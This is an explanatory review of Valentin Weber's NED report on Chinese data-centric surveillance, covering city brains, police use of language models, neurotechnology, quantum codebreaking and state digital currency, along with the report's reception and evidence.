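# "Data-Centric Authoritarianism": the National Endowment for Democracy's report on Chinese frontier technology

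## The report, its author and its central idea

*Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, by Valentin Weber (2025), is a policy report on how the Chinese state gathers data about people and uses it to control them. The International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) in Washington, published it on 11 February 2025. Weber examines four groups of technology: artificial intelligence for surveillance, devices that read the brain or track the body's reactions, quantum technologies, and central bank digital currencies (digital money that a central bank issues directly). For each, he describes how it works, how far China has come, what it could do to civil liberties and how likely it is to spread. He argues mainly that these technologies together give the Chinese authorities new data and new uses for the data they already hold, and that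 exports could spread the same practices to other countries. He ends with seven recommendations for democratic governments and civil society.

### Who made it and who paid

Weber is a senior research fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in Berlin, and wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis comparing Chinese and Russian control of information. He had help choosing the four technologies. Beth Kerley, who runs the Forum's work on emerging technologies, edited the report, and Weber calls her "support and vision" vital to it in his acknowledgements.

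The list goes back to a closed workshop that the Forum held in April 2024 with two Stanford partners, the Global Digital Policy Incubator and a project on China at the Hoover Institution. Weber later said that he and his editors picked the four because they seemed to have the greatest potential effect on human rights, and that the choice also reflected the workshop. The report leaves out genomics, although according to the workshop summary, the Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Getting Ahead of Digital Repression*, China is building the world's largest DNA database and has begun to collect samples from the general population. The report does cover brain-reading devices, even though police use of them is still mostly a proposal. At least two of its notes cite only the workshop, so an outsider cannot trace those claims any further.

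NED is a private, non-profit foundation, set up in 1983 and funded almost entirely by public money. Congress directed that it receive an annual grant through the State Department, as the National Endowment for Democracy (2025) explained in a court complaint. It passes money on to four core institutes and to non-profit groups around the world.

The report came out during a funding crisis at NED. NED alleged that from 22 January 2025 the executive branch had withheld money that Congress had already appropriated for it, and sued on 5 March. WBHM's *Democracy-promoting organization sues the Trump administration over withheld funds* put the missing sum at nearly $240 million and reported that NED had furloughed three-quarters of its staff. According to the court opinion on FindLaw, the government released about $97 million within days but then paid in 30-day portions, and in May the White House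 budget director asked the Senate to end NED's funding. On 11 August Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered the government to stop withholding the 2025 money. She concluded that NED would probably win because the record showed officials holding funds back for policy reasons that the law did not allow.

Congress stood by NED. House members voted down, by 291 to 127, an amendment that would have barred its funding, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*, and in February 2026 Congress enacted $315 million for the year. NED went back to court in March over some $105 million that had still not arrived, then withdrew its request for a second injunction. As of late October 2026 the docket showed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*.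 NED's partners fared worse. The International Republican Institute, one of the four core institutes, dismissed 85 per cent of its staff in 2025 after losing other government grants, its former employee Owen Kirby (2026) wrote in *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?*

### From online control to control offline

In July 2025 Weber explained to the Hoover researcher He Liu how his term differs from the older one, digital authoritarianism, in a Chinese-language interview, *数据中心型专制主义与民主的数字未来* ("Data-Centric Authoritarianism and the Digital Future of Democracy"). Digital authoritarianism, as he uses the term, happens mainly online: censors delete posts, police watch social media, and officials follow payments on Alipay. Data-centric authoritarianism also reaches people offline, above all in cities. The authorities track someone's phone, find the person and order them not to leave an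 area. Weber also pointed to data fusion, in which records that used to be stored separately, such as those from cameras, meters and payment systems, are being joined so that officials can search and analyse them as a whole.

The boundary is somewhat unclear. Weber doesn't formally define the report's title term, and he switches between "data-centric", "data-driven" and "techno-authoritarian". Payment tracking falls on the online side of the line Weber drew for He, yet state digital currency is one of his four technologies. The distinction probably works best as a point about consequences, such as whether a record about someone leads to a deleted post or a police visit.

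Weber builds on the work of Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. In *Double-Edged Sword*, another NED paper, Hoffman (2021) described the Chinese system as "tech-enhanced authoritarianism", meaning that technology strengthens the Communist Party's long-standing methods and does not create fundamentally new ones. Her example is the smart electricity meter, which gives the utility and the customer more accurate readings. The same readings may help police notice unusual behaviour that could point to an illegal gathering. The same equipment provides a public service and supports repression, and people who enjoy the service have little reason to look for its repressive uses.

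Weber keeps all this but puts more emphasis on the data. He also claims more than Hoffman did. At the Hoover Institution's April 2025 panel, *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025), he said that the new technologies were "profoundly changing" the Chinese surveillance state.

In the interview with He, Weber argued that data should help a dictatorship survive because authoritarian governments have historically failed for lack of accurate information from below. Chinese officials now gather complaints about roads and services through city apps and follow people's moods day by day, so they can leave a small protest alone and save the police for a large one. Leaders who say they are following the data are also harder to blame. As a counterexample, Weber said the leadership had all this information during the pandemic but persisted with its zero-Covid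 policy and did not foresee how strongly people would protest.

### What each technology does to data

Weber sorts the four technologies by their effect on data, and this sorting is what makes them one subject.

- Neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) and virtual-reality headsets make new data available, such as brain waves, pupil dilation and eye movements.
- Quantum computers would open existing data. A powerful enough machine could break the public-key encryption that protects most online communication.
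- AI makes sense of data. The leading case is the city brain, a system that fuses a city's data streams and displays the result in a command centre.
- A central bank digital currency centralises data. Today an official who wants someone's spending records must ask a bank or a payment app such as Alipay or WeChat Pay. With the e-CNY, China's state currency, the central bank could see the transactions directly.

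Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin have the opposite effect, because no central authority runs the ledger, and Weber notes that China bans them. Cloud computing is the underlying infrastructure that processes data from cameras and sensors, and is not a separate category in the scheme.

In this scheme, the state obtains data it could not get before, brings it into one place and then uses software to search it for people or patterns. Weber argues that the full stakes become clear only when the technologies are considered together, but they were at very different stages when he wrote. City brains were running in hundreds of Chinese cities, the e-CNY existed but few people chose to use it, and a quantum computer able to break codes was forecast for the early 2030s. The report therefore could not give an example of a Chinese agency combining all four technologies. Weber instead extrapolates their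 combined effect from the individual technologies, mainly from AI.

### Chinese law and company data

Private companies initially hold much of the data in this scheme, and Weber cites two laws to explain how the state can obtain it. The 2017 National Intelligence Law, he writes, compels all Chinese companies, organisations and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services, and the 2021 Data Security Law reinforced that duty. He infers that the Communist Party will have access to whatever Chinese firms collect abroad through police equipment, social media or shopping apps.

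The Personal Information Protection Law followed a Chinese plaintiff's successful lawsuit over a zoo's use of facial recognition. Weber reads the law as restraining companies while leaving state surveillance "legally unconstrained". Weber repeated the point to He, arguing that the seemingly benign legislation is not benign because its privacy rules don't apply to the state.

These are strong readings, and the report's support for them is uneven. Weber cites the statute itself and a 2023 Hoover study by Matthew Johnson for the intelligence law, but only one *New York Times* article for the claim that nothing in law constrains state surveillance. The claim about company data also became stronger as people repeated it. The report says that companies must cooperate. On the Hoover panel, Weber said that the intelligence law requires them to share all data on request, and "even proactively". Then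 Radio Free Asia's *China's homegrown tech boosts global surveillance, social controls* said that companies must hand over any data they harvest from headsets and brain devices. A duty to help when an agency asks is much weaker than a duty to share all data continuously, which is what would give the state the continuous picture Weber has in mind.

His own argument for worrying about the e-CNY supports the weaker reading. On the same panel, he said that the state has to request payment records from the companies and might not be sure of getting everything. If the law already gave the state all company data, a state currency would add very little.

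Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator now at Stanford, compared the technology companies to children whom the party had spanked into obedience, and said that it could nationalise Alipay if it wanted to. Hoffman had similarly argued that a nominally private Chinese company can operate only as long as it serves the party's interests. If they are right, the exact wording of the statutes matters less than the fact that no large company can refuse the party. This is a better argument than the legal one, but it does not show how much data actually moves, or how quickly.

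### Why single out China?

Weber grants that all four technologies can be abused wherever they come from. He concentrates on China because, in his view, the risks are greater where nobody can check the government's power, and developers in such places are more likely to try out repressive uses and make them routine. Weber told He that technology is largely neutral, but that some Chinese products are not, because their makers have built in functions for recognising Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Importers of these products get those functions too.

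In their conversation, He put it to Weber that democracies build much the same systems. The Trump administration, He said, was planning a database of citizens with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and this was not the first American attempt at surveillance infrastructure. Weber called the danger very real and added other examples, such as facial-recognition cameras, phone trackers, social-media monitoring, and aerial surveillance of Baltimore with equipment from the battlefield.

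He replied that the United States still has protections that China lacks. Americans can use Signal, an encrypted messaging app that China blocks, and nearly all American websites encrypt their traffic. Government agencies store their data separately, although he said some people are trying to break down those barriers. A government could quickly start using its existing technology for authoritarian purposes, but changing the courts and the legislature takes time. He thought that if a government kept eroding these safeguards, the American system would eventually resemble China's.

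This answers the objection but also concedes part of it. On Weber's account, the two countries have much the same hardware and differ mostly in their institutions and administrative habits. One of the barriers he relies on is the separation of agency records, which data fusion removes. So the focus on China is defensible as a judgement about where the checks are weakest now, but it would need revising if they weakened elsewhere. Mok was gloomier. He told the Hoover audience that his biggest worry was that democracies were acting more and more like authoritarians, and he pointed to governments that want a way around encryption to fight online crime.

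### Reception

The first coverage came from broadcasters that, like NED, depend on US government money. Three days after the report came out, Voice of America published Ma (2025), *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*, which combines a summary with an interview with Weber. Radio Free Asia added comments from critics of Beijing. One, Wang Juntao, claimed that equipment in Tiananmen Square can measure the blood pressure and emotional state of passers-by. The article gives no evidence for this claim, which goes well beyond what Weber says about existing cameras.

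At a Hoover event that NED co-sponsored, Larry Diamond, a leading scholar of democracy, called the report "remarkable and invaluable". He and Hoover both had ties to the report or its publisher. Hoover had co-hosted the workshop behind the report, and Diamond was a founding editor of the *Journal of Democracy*, which the Forum publishes. Weber thanks peer reviewers in the acknowledgements but does not name them.

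Beijing objects to NED as an institution. The Chinese government attacked it in August 2024, half a year before Weber's report came out. In April 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN ran an opinion piece on NED's annual report by the London-based analyst Adriel Kasonta. He described the foundation as an American instrument of interference that funds opposition to the Chinese government in Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Tibet, and did not mention Weber. Kasonta is right that nearly all of NED's money comes from Congress, which is a reason to ask which subjects NED commissions reports on and which it leaves out. His description of NED as a tool of Washington is harder to reconcile with events in 2025, when the White House tried to abolish its funding and NED sued the government.

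## How AI turns surveillance data into control

AI surveillance is the most widely deployed of the technologies Weber examines. Police can use its main product, the city brain, to go from a record of someone's movements to an arrest within minutes. Chinese police are now adding language models to these systems, and Weber expects the software to start acting against people on its own. The equipment is much better documented than its effects.

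### Inside a city brain

A city brain starts with cameras that record faces and the way people walk, and microphones that record voices. Algorithms reduce each recording to measurements, such as the shape of a nose or eyebrow, and compare them with stored ones to recognise the same person in different places. Weber also lists smart energy meters and the city's records as sources.

The city's cloud servers then join these streams. By linking a face on camera to an identity card and a phone's serial number, the software gives police a name and a phone to follow. It also searches the joined data for patterns and unusual behaviour, such as an activist leaving a geofenced area (a zone whose digital boundary triggers an alert when the person crosses it). The results appear in a command centre as a "digital twin", a live model of the city that maps pedestrians, vehicles, buildings and police units.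 Officers use it to decide whom to send where.

The technology company Alibaba deployed its City Brain in Hangzhou, in eastern China, in 2016. In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, Weber (2025) describes how the system could respond to a protest on the city's rural edge. It would alert the local police, show them the nearest police vehicles and suggest ways to respond, but it might send no alert if the protest stayed below a certain threshold. In the report, Weber adds that the system clears a path through traffic for police vehicles, and he concludes that protests have less time to form before police quell them. This is plausible, but he infers the effect on protests himself, and his source for the faster police journeys is a 2018 post on the blog of Alibaba's own cloud business.

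*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives a better example of speed. It cites a 2020 article in the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security, which reported that the Hangzhou police system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This is also an official success story, and finding one man whose face is already on file is easier than spotting an unplanned crowd.

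Officials want the systems to spot crowds. In Shanghai's Pudong district, the city brain tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to waste-disposal violations, and by 2021 it had at least 290,000 cameras. Ryan and colleagues found a 2023 purchasing document for Zhangjiang, a town in the district, that required software to monitor gatherings in real time and trigger alarms, which the town could pass to the district's city brain. The document did not specify which gatherings should trigger an alarm. The software also had to detect illegally parked cars.

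Hong Kong is also planning a city brain. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), the city's leader, John Lee, announced it in September 2026 as a tool for urban management and emergencies. A senior official later said it was not meant to surveil individuals, although the plan includes a police-led platform for major incidents.

### Control over movement

In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, the authorities have connected facial-recognition cameras to automated controls on people's movements, so someone can lose the freedom to travel because of what the software has inferred. The system still needs a large staff. According to the Global Digital Policy Incubator's summary of the 2024 workshop behind Weber's report, participants mentioned reports of extreme strain on personnel even in Xinjiang.

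Weber also expects trouble for petitioners, people who travel to another city to bring a complaint to the government. A city brain that covers only one city cannot track them once they leave, but if several cities link their systems, officials in the home city could warn those at the destination. Weber points to "megalopolis brains", which link the systems of neighbouring cities, and to a portal that Guangdong province launched in 2021 so that authorities across the Greater Bay Area could recognise each other's identity cards and household registers. The portal makes such tracking easier, but he gives no case of a linked system stopping a petitioner.

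### What language models add

Older censorship software looks for banned words, so users can avoid it by choosing different ones. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can classify a whole post by its meaning. For example, it could label the invented post "Another lovely morning queuing outside the bank that won't return our savings" as angry, even though the post contains no banned words. Weber argues that this lets the authorities identify dissatisfaction with the political system more accurately.

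AI already does much of China's online censorship, according to Ryan and colleagues. But their review of more than 100 job advertisements for content censors found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. Commercial models such as DeepSeek's also handle Uyghur or Tibetan too poorly for censorship, because the market is too small to justify the cost, so the state is funding its own models to monitor speech in those languages.

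Language models also make stored video easier to search. At the Hoover Institution panel, Weber gave the example of asking how a particular car had behaved over the past 24 hours. An officer could get an answer without watching the footage, so police could monitor many more people.

### From awareness to automated action

In his DeepSeek essay, Weber divides the history of Chinese surveillance into three stages.

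- **Awareness**, until the early 2010s: cameras and databases told police where people were and helped predict where they would go next.
- **Decision support**, from the mid-2010s: city brains began to suggest what the police should do.
- **Automated action**, which he thought was just beginning in 2025: AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, would act for the police.

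Weber imagines an AI agent cancelling the holiday trip of someone the state has ordered to stay in one area, or phoning activists after a demonstration to warn them not to attend the next one. It could also question suspects by telephone and analyse their voices for signs of repentance. Officers would still have to confirm each action, but he expects most would simply click "confirm" because the system had always worked before, so the human check might be weak.

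At Hoover, Weber described a more ambitious design, which he said Chinese planners call a "super AI agent". An official would tell it to prevent a repeat of a recent protest. It would direct one agent to identify the participants and another to trace where they had been over the past day, and an agent could then tell their contacts to stop talking to them. Weber presented this as an idea under discussion. A year earlier, the workshop summary had called a system that automates its own responses "still far out". Weber also said that agents for fields such as transport and commerce were already working together in cities, but he did not name a city.

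### What police actually use

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 with downloadable weights, so a police force could run it on its own computers. By February, Hangzhou had announced that its city brain used R1 to help process data, and Ryan and colleagues found similar announcements from many local police bureaus. The bureau in Weiyuan County, in the poor western province of Gansu, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Weber told the Hoover audience that thousands of officers were already learning to use DeepSeek to write reports and search video. In October, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) set out how government bodies should adopt such models but did not recommend a particular one.

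Announcements can make a pilot sound like a finished system. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, concluded that most police applications were still pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Their note for this cites only a 2024 book by the political scientist Minxin Pei, which was published before R1 came out and so cannot show how police used that model. But Ryan and colleagues also judged that generative AI in city brains was at a relatively early stage, and they warned that agencies and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate. This is a particular problem for Weber, who said in the interview with He that he relies most on company announcements because procurement documents have become harder to find.

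China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as soon as an incident starts to develop and reviews the footage of any incidents it missed. Institutions across China had proposed variants over the previous year. Purchases are stronger evidence than patents and proposals, which show what people want to build. OODA Loop's *China Overhauls World's Biggest Surveillance Network With Advanced AI* summarises a *Financial Times* investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts. The investigation found that local governments were installing new AI surveillance systems as Beijing pushed the police towards predicting trouble.

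The most concrete case of a language model being used for political surveillance involves Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In a September 2026 disclosure relayed by Human Rights in China, Anthropic said that operators it suspects of working for the Chinese state used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to compile dossiers and daily situation reports. Their targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports about operations against dissidents. In both cases, people used the software for research and paperwork. None of these accounts describes an agent cancelling a trip or phoning a protester, so on the public evidence, automated action remains a proposal.

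### When the data are wrong

Weber writes that digital data will have an enormous effect on people under an authoritarian government "whether or not the maps they create are always accurate". An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a city has 10 million residents, 1,000 of whom plan to protest, and a prediction system identifies 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 people who plan to protest and 99,990 who don't.

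| | Residents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be protesters | 1,000 | 990 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,980 |

Only 990 of the 100,980 flagged people, or about 1 per cent, intend to protest. Protesters are so rare in the population that even a system described as 99 per cent accurate mostly flags people who are not planning to protest.

The consequences for the other 99,990 people depend on how much effort it takes to act on a flag. According to Weber's report, China had roughly one police officer for every 700 people a decade ago. At that rate the city would have about 14,000 officers, each with seven flagged people. They could not visit everyone, and many would soon learn to ignore the alerts. An automated phone call or travel ban takes almost no effort, so the authorities could use either on all 100,980 people and accept the errors. The third stage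 would therefore make inaccurate predictions more harmful even if the predictions got no worse.

Police can make each alert more likely to be right by watching fewer people. The workshop summary describes systems that monitor "key people", including dissidents and people with mental health problems, and flag any change in their usual travel. Suppose the police in the same invented city watch 20,000 such people, and 500 of them plan to protest. The system would flag 495 protesters and 195 others, so about 72 per cent of its alerts would be right. It would miss the 500 protesters who were not on the list. Everyone on the list would be watched constantly, including the 19,500 who had no plan to protest.

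### Does it prevent protests?

He asked Weber for evidence that the state had used these tools to stop protests, perhaps before they began. Weber conceded that no one can credit the technology with stopping a protest that did not happen, but argued that it must have some effect because governments in China and abroad keep buying it.

This is weak evidence. A city may renew a contract because the system manages traffic well, or because changing supplier is expensive, a problem Weber himself raises in the report. Local officials in China can also gain by following a national priority. The workshop summary suggests another motive, which is that "safe city" systems let leaders claim to have fixed bad policing without reforming the police. Repeat purchases probably show that officials find the systems useful for something, but not that they find them useful for preventing protest.

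He then asked whether a protest that went ahead would mean prediction had failed. Weber answered that the police may choose to leave small protests alone. That may well be how they work, but it makes his claim very hard to test, since both a quiet city and a city with small protests would count as successes. A better test would compare unrest in similar cities with and without the systems, but Weber did not offer such a comparison.

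In *AI-empowered safety* (2026), Ji Jing of the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review* reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and describes AI as a main driver of the country's growing safety. The fall alone doesn't show whether AI or something else caused it, and crime figures are weak evidence about protest.

The evidence is stronger for the effects of surveillance after a protest. China's surveillance network did not prevent the 2022 White Paper protests, in which crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. But Ryan and colleagues report that police then used it to trace even participants who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, and visited them at home with warnings. Such visits may well discourage people from protesting again.

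### Can the rulers trust what they see?

Weber acknowledges in an endnote that city brains could also mislead the people who run them. Citing *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, he describes a feedback loop of distorted information. For instance, people who know the state is watching hide their complaints, and the software then reports that they are content. So leaders keep an unpopular policy, and people become even more careful about what they say. More data would not fix this, because fear would distort the new data too.

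The argument challenges Weber's view that better information helps a dictatorship survive. His own example of zero-Covid, which the leadership kept despite its data, fits the argument fairly well. But it is unclear whether the data failed to show the public's anger or officials saw the anger and carried on regardless. Better software could help only in the first case. In the interview, Weber said that misjudgements of this kind happen every day and that AI cannot yet prevent them.

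Other researchers have since raised related doubts. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the RAND research institute, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They describe AI platforms as a workaround for that fragmentation that may create new vulnerabilities. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue more generally that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

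### Has censorship held Chinese models back?

Before DeepSeek, some analysts thought that censorship would slow China's progress in language models, because developers have less text to train on and must make sure a model never gives a politically unacceptable answer. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard that requires developers to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, whom Weber also cites, point out that past censorship may have removed the examples engineers need to teach a model what to censor.

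Weber takes R1 as strong evidence that Chinese companies were catching up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise concluded that R1 had put Chinese models at the global frontier.

So the strong version of the prediction was wrong. Censorship may still slow progress, but we can't tell by how much from R1's success, since chips and money also affect progress. Chinese developers can also get around part of the data problem through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Weber's essay, DeepSeek used this method. A model can also be both capable and censored. When Ryan and colleagues tested models with 200 politically sensitive images, Alibaba's Qwen showed signs of censorship under every kind of analysis, even when an American company hosted it.

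### Transparency and federated learning

Weber recommends that democracies limit the fusion of data, hold AI developers and users to account, and keep AI systems transparent so that people can check them for bias. In the invented city, publishing the number of false alarms would let a judge see that a flag alone is almost worthless as evidence. Prosecutors in Shanghai use an AI system that reviews evidence and can recommend sentences, and Ryan and colleagues report that defence lawyers cannot inspect or challenge the model. Transparency still depends on a court or legislature that can act on what it learns, so publishing how a city brain works would not by itself stop a city from using one.

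Weber also recommends privacy-preserving technology, such as federated learning. With this method, several hospitals could together train a model to recognise tumours without sharing their patients' scans. A central server sends each hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out for another round.

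The changes can still reveal something about the scans, so engineers may add random noise or use encryption that lets the server see only the combined total. Neither measure protects records on a hospital's own computers from someone with the power to seize them. Federated learning also doesn't limit how the finished model is used. Police forces could train a facial-recognition system together without exchanging photographs, then run it on every camera they own. Because the technique protects only the data used to train a model, it doesn't prevent the harm a city brain does by joining live records about identifiable people.

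## Brain data, quantum codebreaking and state digital money

A city brain can only combine records the state can already read. Weber expects the other technologies to give the state signals from people's brains and eyes, messages that encryption now protects, and a central record of what people buy. He gives no example of Chinese police routinely using any of these. The outlook for encryption has changed most since he wrote, because of discoveries AI companies made in 2026.

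### What headsets record

A virtual-reality headset has to track where its wearer is looking. Small infrared lights shine on the eyes, cameras film the reflections, and software calculates the direction of gaze and the width of the pupils many times a second. Pupils widen in dim light and also with effort or excitement, so these measurements can suggest what someone feels. In Weber's example, an advertiser uses the measurements to tell whether a person liked the look of a passing car.

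Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain more directly. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the tiny voltages that large groups of nerve cells create when they fire together. The skull blurs this signal, and a blink or a clenched jaw can swamp it. To detect emotions, researchers show volunteers scenes meant to frighten or please them, then train software to tell the recordings apart. Academics in Shanghai have done this with people in virtual 3D worlds. The software assigns a label such as "fear", with some error rate, but can't transcribe anyone's thoughts.

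Weber also mentions an experiment in which software produced a rough verbal version of a story that a volunteer imagined. To train the software, each volunteer spent about 16 hours in a room-sized scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else. Police could not use this method on an unwilling suspect wearing a headset.

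China has published more papers on brain-computer interfaces than any other country since 2019, and Weber rates its neurotechnology as world-class. Chinese developers have mostly made wearable devices but are turning to implants. Virtual reality is much less common. Companies shipped about one million headsets in China in 2022, roughly one for every 1,400 people.

### Brainwaves in the interrogation room

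In December 2023, a researcher at the People's Police University of China examined how police could use brain-computer interfaces. One idea was to monitor a suspect's brainwaves during questioning, using the interface as a more advanced lie detector to help reveal fear or anxiety. The same year, a vendor at a surveillance fair in Dubai offered a headset that it said could detect when a suspect was lying. Neither example shows that a Chinese police station has such a device, and Weber acknowledges that wearable devices are very inaccurate.

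The main problem is that innocent people also have good reason to be afraid under interrogation, so even better sensors could not show who is lying by detecting fear. In the interview with He, Weber said that emotion recognition by camera, the nearest existing technology, is highly controversial and scientifically unproven. But companies in China were already selling it for interrogations and threat detection, so Weber reasonably expects the police to be interested in brain data too. Even a poor lie detector may help police get a confession if the suspect believes it works.

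Implants could give more accurate readings, and Chinese companies are developing them. But Weber told He it was hard to imagine the state monitoring a billion people through direct access to their brains within five to ten years. His report also discusses "brainjacking", in which an attacker takes control of someone's implant, though he labels the idea speculative.

China has since increased its support for the industry. In 2025 its industry ministry and six other agencies set out a plan for important technical advances by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The plan makes better Chinese devices more likely but provides little evidence about police demand for them. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, including that governments protect mental privacy. The European Union's AI Act has banned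 emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with medical and safety exceptions, but the ban does not cover interrogations.

Weber wants democracies to go further and ban real-time police access to brain data and to personal data from immersive systems. A ban on only real-time access would leave a large gap, because police could still get stored records. He warns elsewhere in the report that police might get brain data stored on the phone or in the cloud app that a headset syncs with.

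### How a quantum computer would break encryption

When two phones start an encrypted chat, they use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key, then scramble their messages with that key. The first step depends on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used system, everyone can see the product of two large primes, but only someone who knows the primes can undo the encryption. The product usually has more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes fast enough to be useful.

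In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find a number's prime factors by looking for a repeating pattern. For 15, one such pattern comes from the powers of 7. Dividing each power in turn by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat. The second remainder, halfway through the cycle, is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the prime factors of 15.

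The cycle for a 600-digit number is far too long to write out. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, to process many positions in the cycle together. It then makes the wrong answers cancel out, so measuring the qubits reveals the cycle's length. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common public-key system.

This shortcut works for a few kinds of problem with the right structure. Weber also suggests that quantum computers could speed up AI surveillance, and notes that the Chinese company Origin Quantum advertises its technology for speech and image recognition. The company's advertising is weak evidence for that claim, and Shor's method doesn't help with recognising faces.

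### Harvest now, decrypt later

An intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it has a machine that can read them. Weber's report, citing a 2022 publication by Germany's information-security office, puts such machines in the early 2030s. Weber told He that they could arrive in 2030, 2035 or later.

Suppose a group of exiles has to keep its contacts in China secret for 10 years and needs 3 years to change its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its encryption arrives in 8. A message sent today must stay secret until year 10, so it is exposed for two years. A message sent just before the group finishes switching must stay secret until year 13, so it is exposed for five. In general, some messages will be exposed whenever the secrecy period plus the switching time is longer than the wait for the computer. Even an instant switch would not protect messages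 that someone had already recorded.

Most messages do not need protection for that long. Weber told He that in ten years China would probably not care about someone's grocery shopping or where they had been this year. It might still care about an activist's relatives in China, whom it could use to pressure the activist.

Weber lists WeChat among the services exposed to this kind of attack, but the Chinese state hardly needs a quantum computer to read WeChat messages. The app's owner can read them and has to cooperate with the authorities. Codebreaking would matter more for people abroad and for people in China who manage to use tools such as Signal or the Tor browser.

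### Is China ahead?

Weber writes that, as of 2023, China was investing four times as much in quantum technology as the US government planned to spend, citing an April 2023 article on the trade website Quantum Insider. The ratio matches a widely repeated McKinsey comparison from that period, which put China's announced public funding at about $15 billion and America's at under $4 billion. The estimate is old and counts announced funding rather than money spent. It also leaves out private investment, which is large in the United States, so it doesn't show that China has four times the capability.

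The report's publication figures also need careful reading, because they show China leading in two fields that protect messages. China produced 33.9 per cent of the leading research in post-quantum cryptography (encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum ones), against 12.1 per cent for the United States. In quantum communication, it led by 33.6 to 16.8 per cent. Weber gives no such lead for quantum computing, which would be used to break encryption. Weber told He that experts had refuted some Chinese claims to have cracked encryption, and that nobody could easily compare the two countries' machines without proper benchmarks.

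### The weak points in quantum networks

Quantum communication sends a secret key as single particles of light. An eavesdropper who intercepts the particles disturbs them, and the people at each end can detect this. But optical fibre absorbs light, and no device can copy an unknown quantum state to boost the signal. Long networks therefore use relay nodes, which turn the key back into ordinary data and send it on encrypted with a new quantum key. Anyone who controls a node can copy the key. The roughly 2,000-kilometre line between Beijing and Shanghai has 32 of these nodes.

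Weber worries that a government buying such a network, or the seller's home country, could put a backdoor into the nodes. China has tested a quantum link with Russia by satellite. A 2019 project was supposed to connect both countries with India and South Africa, but Weber found no mention of it after 2021.

He predicted, without citing a known case, that China would never fully succeed in quantum cryptography because it would always build in backdoors. But the Chinese government also has its own secrets to protect, which gives it a reason to keep at least some of its networks secure.

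### Two layers of encryption

Weber advises civil society groups, especially in repressive countries, to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. The new methods could have undiscovered flaws, so he describes the usual precaution of adding them on top of traditional encryption. If the two are combined well, an attacker has to break both layers to read the message.

He also urges democracies not to put backdoors into the new systems. At the Hoover Institution panel, he called the transition a dangerous moment because governments replacing their encryption would be tempted to add access for the police. Mok said criminals would soon get hold of any secret key made for law enforcement. He added that American officials had come to support encryption only after Chinese hackers broke into US telephone companies.

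In late 2026, news about both layers came out within three days. The first item was about lattices, the mathematical basis of the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest a given position. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the encryption more efficient but give attackers something to exploit.

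Anthropic found a quantum attack that exploits them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined it before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack was far slower than existing ones against the two current standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. It would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack becomes more effective as each structured part of the lattice gets bigger, but stronger versions of the standards use more parts of a fixed size.

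CIRG expects someone to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the transition, using hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up.

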